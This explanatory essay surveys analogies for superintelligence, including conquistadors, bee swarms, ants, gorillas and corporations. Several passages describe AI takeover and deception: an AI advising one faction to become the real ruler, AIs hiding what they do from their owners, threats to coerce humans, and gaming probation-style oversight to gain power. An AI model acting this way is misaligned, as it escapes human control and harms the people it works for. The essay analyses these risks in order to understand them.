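A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying could nearly stop. If AIs did all the sensitive work inside a data centre, no human would know enough to leak it and no human spy could get in. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or imposed a very severe trade embargo. The main obstacle would then be political rather than economic, and others would have to act while they were still strong enough to stop it.

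### Would human owners stay in control?

If wealth can compound into control, people who are wealthy when AGI arrives might expect to keep control themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from a simple model in which whoever owns today's resources also owns the resources they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, each person's share would stay the same forever. History doesn't look like this, and Christiano's main explanation is that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation. Once machines do the work, owners can keep nearly everything productive. He thinks it plausible, but not certain, that the distribution of influence would then stay fixed for a very long time. He also warns that much of that influence might end up serving the machines' values.

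According to the argument that capital will matter more than ever, AI also removes the trouble with hiring talented people. Bezos could not buy a second SpaceX, but anyone with enough computers could run another copy of the best AI engineer, which would have no artistic vision or rival mission to get in the way. Most people would lose the bargaining power their work gives them, because they could no longer strike and states would not need them as workers or soldiers. A universal basic income might keep them comfortable, but it would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power. Ambitious outsiders could also no longer use talent to beat established wealth.

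Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disagrees. He points to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but had little influence within one or two centuries. Growth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and much of it went to new firms that outsiders found hard to invest in. The landowners also didn't know how much a site was worth to a factory builder, so they couldn't charge the full amount. Millidge expects human owners to lose their position to AIs in the same way, even if the law protects their property throughout and they grow richer in absolute terms.

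Millidge argues that established owners' share of wealth can shrink through compounding. Suppose they keep 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth and newcomers get 1%. If new wealth soon far exceeds old wealth, the established owners' share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they probably keep less than 50% of the new wealth, and at 50% their share would fall to about 3% after five rounds. Fast growth shortens the rounds, so their share falls sooner.

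The decline of the aristocracy is a good precedent for one group of owners replacing another, but the landowners lost out to other people, the industrialists who owned the steam engines. For human owners as a whole to lose out, AIs must be able to keep some of what they produce, either because the law lets them own property or because their owners can't tell what they are doing. The second case is like the gold mine, with a miner who understands mining far better than the employer does. Economists have built very few models in which the agent is the more capable party, so their work gives little idea of how large the rents would be. The believers in capital assume that AIs will do whatever their owners pay for, in which case the danger is a permanent human elite. If that assumption is wrong, AIs could make the decisions even while humans remained the legal owners.

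### Small groups that took over empires

While growth and investment are peaceful routes to power, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) looks at violent ones in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was responding to the view that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

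Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later the capital of an empire of several million people had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better but far from overwhelming. He thinks they were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy because Spain and Portugal, unlike their opponents, had experience with this sort of conquest.

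Historians object to the way such stories are usually told. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight books, calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive Indigenous empires, because they did not do it alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, joined him because he was useful for their own political goals. *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (Restall, 2023; first published in 2003) says that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

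The other objection is that disease helps explain the conquests. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's book, he lists five factors behind the outcome, beginning with epidemic disease and then disunity among Indigenous peoples. Dyck, by contrast, praises the recent histories for moving beyond popular explanations based on technology and disease. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. Plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. This is a reasonable answer for the Indian Ocean, but Albuquerque's case is the least dramatic of the three because he took ports rather than whole empires.

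The point about allies refutes the picture of a few hundred men beating an empire by themselves, but it weakens Kokotajlo's explanation less than it first seems to, because he already relies on diplomacy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise advise one human faction against another and become the real ruler by the time its side had won. The role of allies also fits Patel's claim that power depends on getting people to cooperate, although the people who cooperated with Cortés had badly misjudged him. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well.

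In the discussion after the talk, one participant compared conquest with great fortunes. The richest people have perhaps a million times as much money as an ordinary person, but they are not a million times cleverer, more hard-working or luckier. They were good enough to stay at the top of an enterprise that could grow to the size of the world economy. If that is right, we can't predict how much power a superintelligence would gain just by knowing how much cleverer it is than we are. It might need only a modest advantage if nothing stopped it from growing.

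## What do ant colonies, bee swarms and the gap between apes and humans show?

People use animals in two unrelated analogies for superintelligence. In the first, an ant colony or bee swarm is a small working model of collective superintelligence, because it is a group of simple creatures that can act like one mind. In the second, gorillas or individual ants are the weaker party, because a superintelligence might relate to humans roughly as humans relate to them. Ants appear in both analogies, but a colony's intelligence is not evidence of how a stronger species treats a weaker one.

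### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

In late spring, the queen and about half the workers of a strong honeybee colony leave to found a new one. Up to 10,000 bees hang from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree, ideally one with more than 20 litres of space and a small entrance. The biologist Thomas Seeley and two colleagues explained in American Scientist (2006) how the scouts settle on one site. They ran many of their experiments on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that the bees had to consider the researchers' nest boxes.

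A scout who finds a site flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance shows the direction, and the length of each run shows the distance. She may perform 100 or more circuits after her first visit to an excellent site, but only about a dozen after a first visit to a mediocre one. She keeps revisiting the site and performs about 15 fewer circuits each time, until she stops dancing for it.

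This fading exaggerates the differences between sites. A scout who starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who starts with 30 performs only 30 + 15 = 45. In general,

total circuits = n(n + 15) / 30

where n is the number in the first dance. Here, a first dance three times as long produces seven times as much advertising.

Bees that follow a dance to a site inspect it themselves, and dance for it only if they approve. According to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees that visit a site visit only one. The swarm therefore compares a dozen sites, although hardly any individual bee does.

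Scouts also interfere with dances for rival sites. A scout butts her head against the dancer and gives a short buzz, and after several of these stop signals the dancer usually quits. Seeley et al. (2011) offered two swarms a pair of identical boxes and marked the visitors to one box pink and to the other yellow. Before the swarms had chosen, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts who had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts who had visited the same box as the dancer.

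Stop signals matter most when two sites are equally good. The model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats the swarm as a single organism. For two sites, let x and y be the shares of scouts committed to each, and u the share committed to neither. Then

rate of change of x = γu + ρux − αx − βxy

The terms stand for scouts who find the site themselves, scouts recruited by dances, scouts who lose interest, and scouts silenced by stop signals from the other camp. If the sites are equally good, the equation for the other site is the same with x and y swapped. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that a lead of x − y changes at the rate (ρu − α)(x − y). Without stop signals, the swarm settles at a point where ρu is less than α, so any lead shrinks and the two camps stay equal in size. Stop signals send committed scouts back to the uncommitted pool, which raises u.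 If the signals are strong enough, ρu exceeds α, and a chance lead of a few bees grows until one site wins.

Swarms began to prepare for flight before all the scouts agreed, once about 15 bees were at one box at the same time, which meant about 150 were visiting it overall. To test whether this quorum was the trigger, Seeley's team placed five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Four swarms then took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. After sensing a quorum, scouts run through the cluster making a high-pitched piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. This preparation usually takes an hour or more, which gives the remaining dissenters time to drop out. If a swarm takes off while scouts are still dancing strongly for different sites, it can't fly away and has to settle again.

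Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well this works by giving each of five swarms one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, which bees accept but like less. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If swarms chose at random, the probability of exactly four successes would be 0.0064. In one trial the swarm picked the large box even though it had found a smaller one nearly four hours earlier. In the failed trial, the scouts who visited the large box hardly danced for it, and nobody knows why. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 99%. The researchers also had to define a good nest as one that bees prefer, so the experiment shows that swarms get what bees want, but only indirectly that they get what helps them survive.

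### When the colony does worse than the ant

Ant colonies also choose nests as a group, and researchers can test a colony and a single ant on the same problem. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt of Arizona State University offered ants eight nests, half of them good and half poor. Science News reported that lone ants chose a good nest only 50% of the time, no better than chance, because they had too many options to keep track of. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two nests, and the colony made better choices.

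*Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which ants chose between two nests, one better than the other by varying amounts. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Recruitment explains both results because it turns a slight preference into a clear majority. This helps when the evidence is faint, but it can also lock the colony into a poor nest that a few ants happened to find first, whereas a lone ant that sees both nests picks the obviously better one.

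Biologists often call such a colony a superorganism, because its members are like cells in a body. Brains may decide much as scouts do. In some models of primate brains, groups of neurons collect evidence for different options and inhibit each other until one group reaches a threshold. The word "superorganism" also refers to shared interests. In Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues' *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, ants and people had to manoeuvre a large load through narrow openings. Ants did better in groups, but according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, a group of people who could talk did about as well as its average member. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told SciTechDaily that ants in a nest are all sisters and have common interests. In other species, interests within a colony can conflict. Honeybee workers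 sometimes lay their own eggs, and other workers eat nearly all of them.

Swarms are good evidence that a group can solve a problem none of its members understands, but poor evidence that a group of simple parts can solve problems in general, as a superintelligence would have to. A waggle dance can convey only direction, distance and enthusiasm, so bees can't use it to tell each other about a new pesticide. Evolution also had millions of years to tune the size of the quorum and how quickly dances fade. When Seeley's team varied these in a computer model, a smaller quorum led to hasty mistakes, and dances that faded more slowly led to split decisions. The brain is a better example of general ability arising from simple parts, since a neuron understands even less than a bee, but swarms show that the parts don't have to be in the same head.

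### The gorillas' position

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans are weaker, but a modest advantage in general intelligence let them develop language, technology and complex societies. He argues that if machines gained a similar advantage over humans, our fate would depend on the machines.

This is a claim about who would be in control, and gorillas fit it well. As with lions, people have both harmed and protected them, and the gorillas had no say in either. People cleared the gorillas' forests for farmland, but guards and vets also helped raise the number of mountain gorillas from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand.

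The obvious disanalogy is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas we get to build the superintelligence. Bostrom himself mentions this as our one advantage, but it is a large one only if builders can choose what a superintelligence wants.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow managed to make humans do what ants want, and asks whether any version of this would satisfy the ants. He answers with seven imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants.

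In the simplest version, humans only build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so the colonies die when a disease arrives. If humans are instead rewarded for killing anteaters, they breed them on vast farms, release them next to ant hills and kill them at the last moment. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, since they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer then restricts what the humans may do. If they may only give information, they can tell ants where the food is but can't explain a fungus. If they may only take actions that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the nest but can't develop a fungicide.

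Looser rules bring other problems. In one memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred but may change anything else. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the hill but leave the ants on Earth, because moving them would alter it. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some ants on trips at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

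An AI limited to what we understand would waste most of its ability, while an AI free to go further would do things we can't judge. How much this dilemma matters depends on whether humans would really be in the position of ants. People can state a goal without understanding the means, as a patient does when asking a surgeon to stop a pain. They can also ask for an explanation, and may learn enough to follow it. Conitzer considers whether humans could understand everything important given enough time and help, but he sees no grounds for confidence that they could. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they use the theory very successfully without such a grasp.

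Conitzer also suspects that many researchers who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want, have a less capable machine in mind. It might be far better than humans only at engineering, or might imitate people well without understanding much. Their methods could work for such a machine, but he objects to assuming that they would also work for something as far above us as we are above ants.

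### Why don't we trade with ants?

Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful things for us that we mostly couldn't get by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to cracks in walls, chasing pests off crops, or just leaving the kitchen when asked. She is answering the argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans because we don't trade with ants. She thinks this argument misunderstands why we don't, since it implies that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take.

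She also estimates the price of having ants sweep a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. One species strips the meat from a carcass within weeks, which she takes to mean about 70 grams a day for a 1.5-kilogram animal. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so a colony could sweep it for $5 a day. These figures are rough guesses, but they are enough to show that a deal is possible.

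Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't make them an offer. Ants don't understand what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

One objection is that a superintelligence might find our concepts as crude as we would find an ant's. She replies that even a very simple deal, such as "Go over there and we won't kill you", would be worth a lot to both ants and people. This is convincing, and it also partly answers Conitzer's worry, since two parties can agree on a boundary without understanding each other's plans.

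A stronger objection is that machines may eventually do everything humans can do. Grace accepts this, but notes that machines could become powerful before then, and that humans might keep many niche uses for a while. The history of horses suggests how such a period could end. People communicated with horses well enough to employ them for thousands of years. Then engines became cheaper, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on. If the land and energy that keep a person alive would produce more for an AI in some other use, the AI gains by taking them, unless law, force or its own wishes prevent it.

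Communication also makes coercion possible. Nobody can force ants to clean a pipe, because ants don't understand threats. Humans do, which is why slavery has been possible throughout history. Grace has shown that ants are bad evidence against trade with AI, but an AI that could talk to us could also use threats to get our labour.

### Was it the brain or the culture?

Bostrom compares humans with gorillas and attributes human dominance to intelligence. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. On this view, a fairly small biological change eventually allowed one kind of ape to reach the Moon, so improving minds further might have equally dramatic results.

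The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), gives most of the credit to culture, meaning the skills and knowledge that people learn from each other. He argues that people are not very impressive without it. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. They learned to eat nardoo, a fern that the locals used for flour, but apparently not how to prepare it safely, which no individual could easily have worked out, even with a large human brain. Burke and Wills grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and died. Their companion John King survived because a local group, the Yandruwandha, took him in.

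The timing also supports Henrich's view. People with brains as large as ours have existed for around 300,000 years, but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Human biology changed little while human power grew enormously, so bigger brains can't explain most of that growth.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. This suggests that human brains are not simply better at everything.

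Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups build on what their members discover. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each requiring the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and shared their rewards.

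Critics have objected that such tests favour children, who have grown up among people and are tested by a human, while many of the apes had lived in sanctuaries. The children were also very young, and an adult human would easily beat a chimpanzee at the physical problems. But an adult has had decades of culture as well as a more mature brain, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes who grow up with it don't acquire much of it. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua never learned to speak, but the boy began to copy her food calls. It seems most likely that a change in the brain made people unusually good at learning from each other, and that thousands of generations of learning produced most of the remaining gap between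 apes and humans. Henrich would largely agree, since he thinks that culture and genes evolved together and that brains grew partly because there was more and more to learn.

### What each view predicts for AI

If better individual brains explain human success, the forecast depends on how well a single machine can think. A laboratory that found a better design might quickly leave everyone else behind, much as humans left chimpanzees behind. Paul Christiano disputed this in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change in what it selected for could bring large gains. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so they are less likely to have missed such easy gains.

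If culture explains the gap between apes and humans, a brilliant machine that had to work everything out for itself might do no better than Burke and Wills. But language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they start with much of what culture has accumulated. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this makes the human leap a poor precedent for AI. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and human abilities grew rapidly once people found a way to pass knowledge on. AI training has no such barrier to remove, because each new model can already learn from what people and earlier models have written.

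Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect the same leap again, but it doesn't imply that progress will be slow. People need about twenty years to absorb a small part of their culture, and they pass it on imperfectly. Machines can make exact copies of what one of them has learned, so groups of AI agents might accumulate knowledge much faster than any human society.

On the cultural view, gorillas, like lions, lost out to a civilisation's tools, which millions of people developed over many generations, rather than to any one clever person. If so, a machine slightly cleverer than any one person would be much less dangerous than Bostrom's comparison suggests if it had to start from nothing, though a language model does not.

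## Are companies and governments already superintelligent?

People now use organisations to do much of what gorillas can't. A company can design a passenger jet and a tax office can assess a whole country's taxes, but no individual could do either. Some writers conclude that humans have lived alongside something like superintelligence for centuries, but they disagree about what follows. Some think it shows that companies are the real danger. Others find it reassuring, either because companies have made people much richer or because laws have kept companies more or less under control.

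DeepMind's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of experts, which almost automatically rules out companies and governments. But a company could still resemble a superintelligence in the ways that matter for a particular conclusion.

### The case for yes

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are intelligent agents. He uses a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation fits this definition, and it also has goals, plans and resources. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons by following set business processes, or by having one person propose a decision and others check it against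 the corporation's priorities before anyone acts. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same genus.

Kuipers argues that a large corporation is a separate agent from the people who run it, and points out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers accepts that Jobs lost a political fight with other managers, but thinks corporations reach decisions through such fights, much as groups of neurons compete until one wins. This is a fair comparison, and bee swarms choose a home in a similar way.

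Corporations also have some advantages over people. They can outlive all their members, so their investments can compound for longer than a lifetime, and the largest negotiate with states as equals. Kuipers describes a dystopia, which he thinks is avoidable, where corporations subjugate people without wiping them out, as people have done with chickens and dairy cows. However, he does not call corporations superintelligent, and the textbook definition is too broad to show that they are, since even a thermostat meets it by sensing the temperature and acting on it. He also thinks corporations have no imagination of their own. Apple, for example, needed someone like Jobs to imagine new products.

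In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, treats machines, bureaucracies and markets as one family of artificial intelligences, which people invented to process more information than a single mind can handle. All three first reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on a form or prices. They then look for patterns in those inputs, or check whether the inputs fit a known pattern, without working out what causes the pattern.

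When someone claims disability benefit, for example, a government office reduces their life to a short list of answers, such as a diagnosis, a date and a monthly income. An official compares the answers with the rules and accepts or refuses the claim. Danzig calls such systems "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid". Because everyone fills in the same boxes, thousands of officials can process millions of claims, and two people who give the same answers should get the same result. But a fact that has no box doesn't count, even if it is obviously important.

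He limits this account to the lower levels of a bureaucracy, because senior officials can ask why a rule exists and change it. His view of machines is also dated, because he was writing about the deep learning systems of early 2022. He thought those systems had no insight into causes, but current models can often explain why a program crashes and then fix it. The account still explains well how an office can handle far more cases than any of its staff could alone. It doesn't show that the office is cleverer than its staff, because a reliable way of sorting claims is little help with an unfamiliar problem.

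Danzig argues that bureaucracies and markets are only as powerful as their data allow, and he expects the same to be true of any machine. Even a superintelligence in command of weapons would need to know where its targets were. He therefore thinks that people who worry about powerful machines should worry just as much about data, especially data about people. The need for data would only loosely constrain a machine that could buy data, steal it or persuade people to hand it over.

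### Supervising machines like junior officials

The comparison also leads Danzig to propose supervising intelligent machines the way organisations supervise new officials, because the machines change over time and meet situations that no test covered. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification before it enters service, and afterwards check mainly for wear. Organisations train and test a new official, but they also put her on probation, audit her work, and give her more responsibility only if she does well. Under Danzig's proposal, overseers would keep reviewing what a machine had done, and would widen or withdraw its permissions accordingly.

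This is sensible for a machine that makes honest mistakes, because people can judge from its record how far to trust it. It is less effective if a machine behaves well only to gain more power, a problem that organisations already have with ambitious officials. Supervisors must also be able to keep up. If an official decides twenty cases a day, an auditor can read a good sample of them, but an AI might decide a million, for reasons the auditor can't follow. Societies took centuries to develop their controls on officials, and Danzig thinks they will have to develop controls on machines much faster.

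### Designing an airliner and playing Go

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that corporations are not superintelligent. It compares them with superintelligences one ability at a time.

Companies do best at tasks that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because some can work on the wings while others work on the landing gear or the software. Each team needs to know only how its own part must fit the rest, and can test much of its work before the aircraft is assembled. The finished aircraft draws on more expertise than one person could acquire in a lifetime, but each part is only as good as human specialists can make it.

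People can't divide up the choice of a move in a board game the way they divide up the design of an aircraft. Arbital imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, before programs could beat the best professionals. The company could let its strongest employee play, but it would probably play little better than he would alone, and so would lose to the world champion. Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive.

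The company could instead ask everyone for a move and pick the best suggestion. If the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve, the gains level off quickly, as they do when choosing among embryos. On average, the best of 1,000 suggestions beats a typical one by only about twice as much as the best of 10 does. The real gain would be even smaller, because colleagues with similar training have similar ideas.

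Someone also has to recognise the best suggestion. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of its 37th move, which a commentator first took for a mistake. Managers who shared that opinion would have rejected the move if an employee had proposed it. Companies can sometimes avoid this problem by running a test. A launch can show that a strange rocket design works even if the managers doubted it. But rockets are expensive, and nobody can try out a merger or a war and then undo it.

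### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against everyone who wanted to join, and won. Arbital cites this as a sign that adding people does little to improve strategy.

More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each pair of moves took 48 hours. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, four young advisers had 12 hours to write recommendations, the public had 18 hours to discuss and vote, and Microsoft, which hosted the game, spent 6 hours checking the votes. The World Team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it won well under half of them. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move. In one round, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. The World Team resigned after 62 moves and four months.

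Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* interprets the same game as a success for the crowd. Every member was weaker than Kasparov, most of them far weaker, and he was reading the team's public discussion. Yet he said he had put more effort into this game than into any other, and he often couldn't tell who was winning. A previous crowd had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov, and Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, gathered ideas from the forum and from stronger players. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for each, so people could build on earlier analysis instead of repeating it. The World followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

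The World also followed Krush's advice on the move that lost the game. Computer analysis after the game showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54. The other three advisers all recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's suggestion, which lost it. Ant colonies can similarly get stuck with a poor nest. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery*, a review of a later book by Nielsen, instead blames a compromised vote at move 51. That is probably wrong, since the position was still a draw after that move and Microsoft said that vote-stuffing had mattered only at move 59.

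One reader of Nielsen's essay, a strong tournament player, doubted that the crowd had contributed much. He argued that the weak voters scattered their votes over many bad moves, so the experts' choices won anyway. He thought Kasparov was in effect playing Krush and a few grandmasters, at a pace that removed much of his usual advantage in calculation and memory. He would have bet on three good grandmasters to beat Kasparov under those conditions. Nielsen replied that Krush had drawn on useful suggestions from many people. The game is good evidence that a well-organised group can play better than any of its members, but not that the group needs 50,000 people.

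Later games don't suggest that size is decisive either. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024. A year later, more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen. LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* reports that the host, Chess.com, had expected him to win by a wide margin. The crowd had five coaches, but nearly lost a piece on the fifth move. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that 35% voted for the blunder, which fell only 700 votes short of being chosen.

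A commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations thinks that a group of ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, could think as deeply as a greater mind, and perhaps even as fast. Krush's tree of moves gives some support to the claim about depth, but the one about speed is much harder to defend.

### Why adding people stops helping

However many people a company hires, as AISafety.info notes, it will never write an operating system in one minute. Amdahl's law explains why. The computer designer Gene Amdahl devised it for machines with several processors, but it applies to people too. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the remaining steps must follow one another, then

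speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A project that would take one person 100 weeks might include 10 weeks of steps that must happen in order, such as settling the overall design, so p is 0.9. Ten people would finish in 10 + 90/10 = 19 weeks, and a hundred in about 11. Even a million people would need more than 10 weeks, so the speed-up can never reach tenfold.

Amdahl's law is optimistic, because it assumes that the workers don't have to talk to each other. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Suppose everyone on the project has to spend half a working day, or 0.1 weeks, keeping up with each colleague. Then

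weeks needed = 10 + 90/N + 0.1 × (N − 1)

| People | Pairs | Weeks without communication | Weeks with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 45 | 19 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 435 | 13 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 10.1 | 110 |

The best size for this team is 30, the square root of 90/0.1. Beyond that, each new person takes up more of the others' time than he saves them, and a thousand people take longer than one person working alone. The half-day is an invented figure, but if each colleague takes up any fixed amount of time, adding people eventually slows the team down.

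Companies avoid most of these links by giving each person a single manager, so a thousand people need 999 links rather than nearly half a million. But a manager can't pass on everything her staff know, so she condenses it into a report, which her own manager condenses further. The narrow inputs that Danzig describes are therefore partly a result of a company's size. They help explain how a company can make a mistake that many of its employees foresaw.

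Arbital uses the idea of relative efficiency to compare companies with a superintelligence. A system is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. Companies are often not efficient relative to individual people, as when staff correctly warn that a project will run late, or when an outsider can see a better strategy than the company's. A superintelligence should be efficient relative to any human.

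Amdahl's law limits the speedup from adding people less when they can share almost all of the work. Suppose an airliner takes 10,000 person-years to design, of which only five must happen in order. Then 5,000 people could in principle finish in about seven years, roughly 1,400 times as fast as one person, but no number of people could finish in less than five. A mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a human could do five years of step-by-step thinking in less than two days, although it would still have to wait for wind-tunnel tests.

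An organisation can get through a huge amount of work and still be slow to react. A tax office, for example, may process millions of returns a year but take months to answer a letter. This slowness makes companies easier to govern, because even a slow government can often keep up with them, but a superintelligence could be fast as well as productive.

Companies also have little power to improve how they think. They can reorganise, but most of their thinking happens in human brains, which they can't redesign. A machine, by contrast, might be able to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. According to Arbital, companies' crude attempts at self-improvement tend to leave them with too many rules, and very few companies even use internal prediction markets, a known way to improve forecasts.

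### Are some groups generally cleverer than others?

A superintelligence must be good at nearly everything, so it matters whether groups have anything like general ability. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 192 groups of three to five people to see whether those that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) reports that a single factor accounted for about 43–44% of the variance in groups' performance across tasks. Groups' scores on this factor also predicted their results on a separate task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for architectural design.

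More surprisingly, the average intelligence of the members hardly mattered. Its correlation with the group factor was 0.15, so it explained only about 2% of the variance. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak. If this is right, a company might become cleverer by running its meetings differently, without hiring cleverer people.

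Later research has cast doubt on this. *High-performing teams* (2024) cites work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. The group factor would then mostly reflect individual intelligence. Woolley and her colleagues have replicated their findings several times, but replications by the original team are less persuasive than independent ones. Their test of emotional sensitivity, which asks people to judge feelings from pictures of eyes, may also not distinguish well between people. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that scores often bunch near the top.

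Even if the group factor is real, it does not make any group superintelligent. It compares small groups with each other, so it can show that one committee is generally better than another, but not that either can do what no individual could. *Collective intelligence in teams* describes separate research on "synergy", which is more relevant because it is about whether a group gains anything from working together. That gain seems to depend heavily on the task and the organisation. People gained little from working together on the load-moving puzzle that researchers also gave to ants, but the World Team played far better than its average member could have.

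### Do companies really maximise profit?

The comparison is often about goals rather than ability. On this view, a company maximises profit and disregards everything else people value, like the AI in a well-known thought experiment that turns the world into paperclips because its only goal is to make them.

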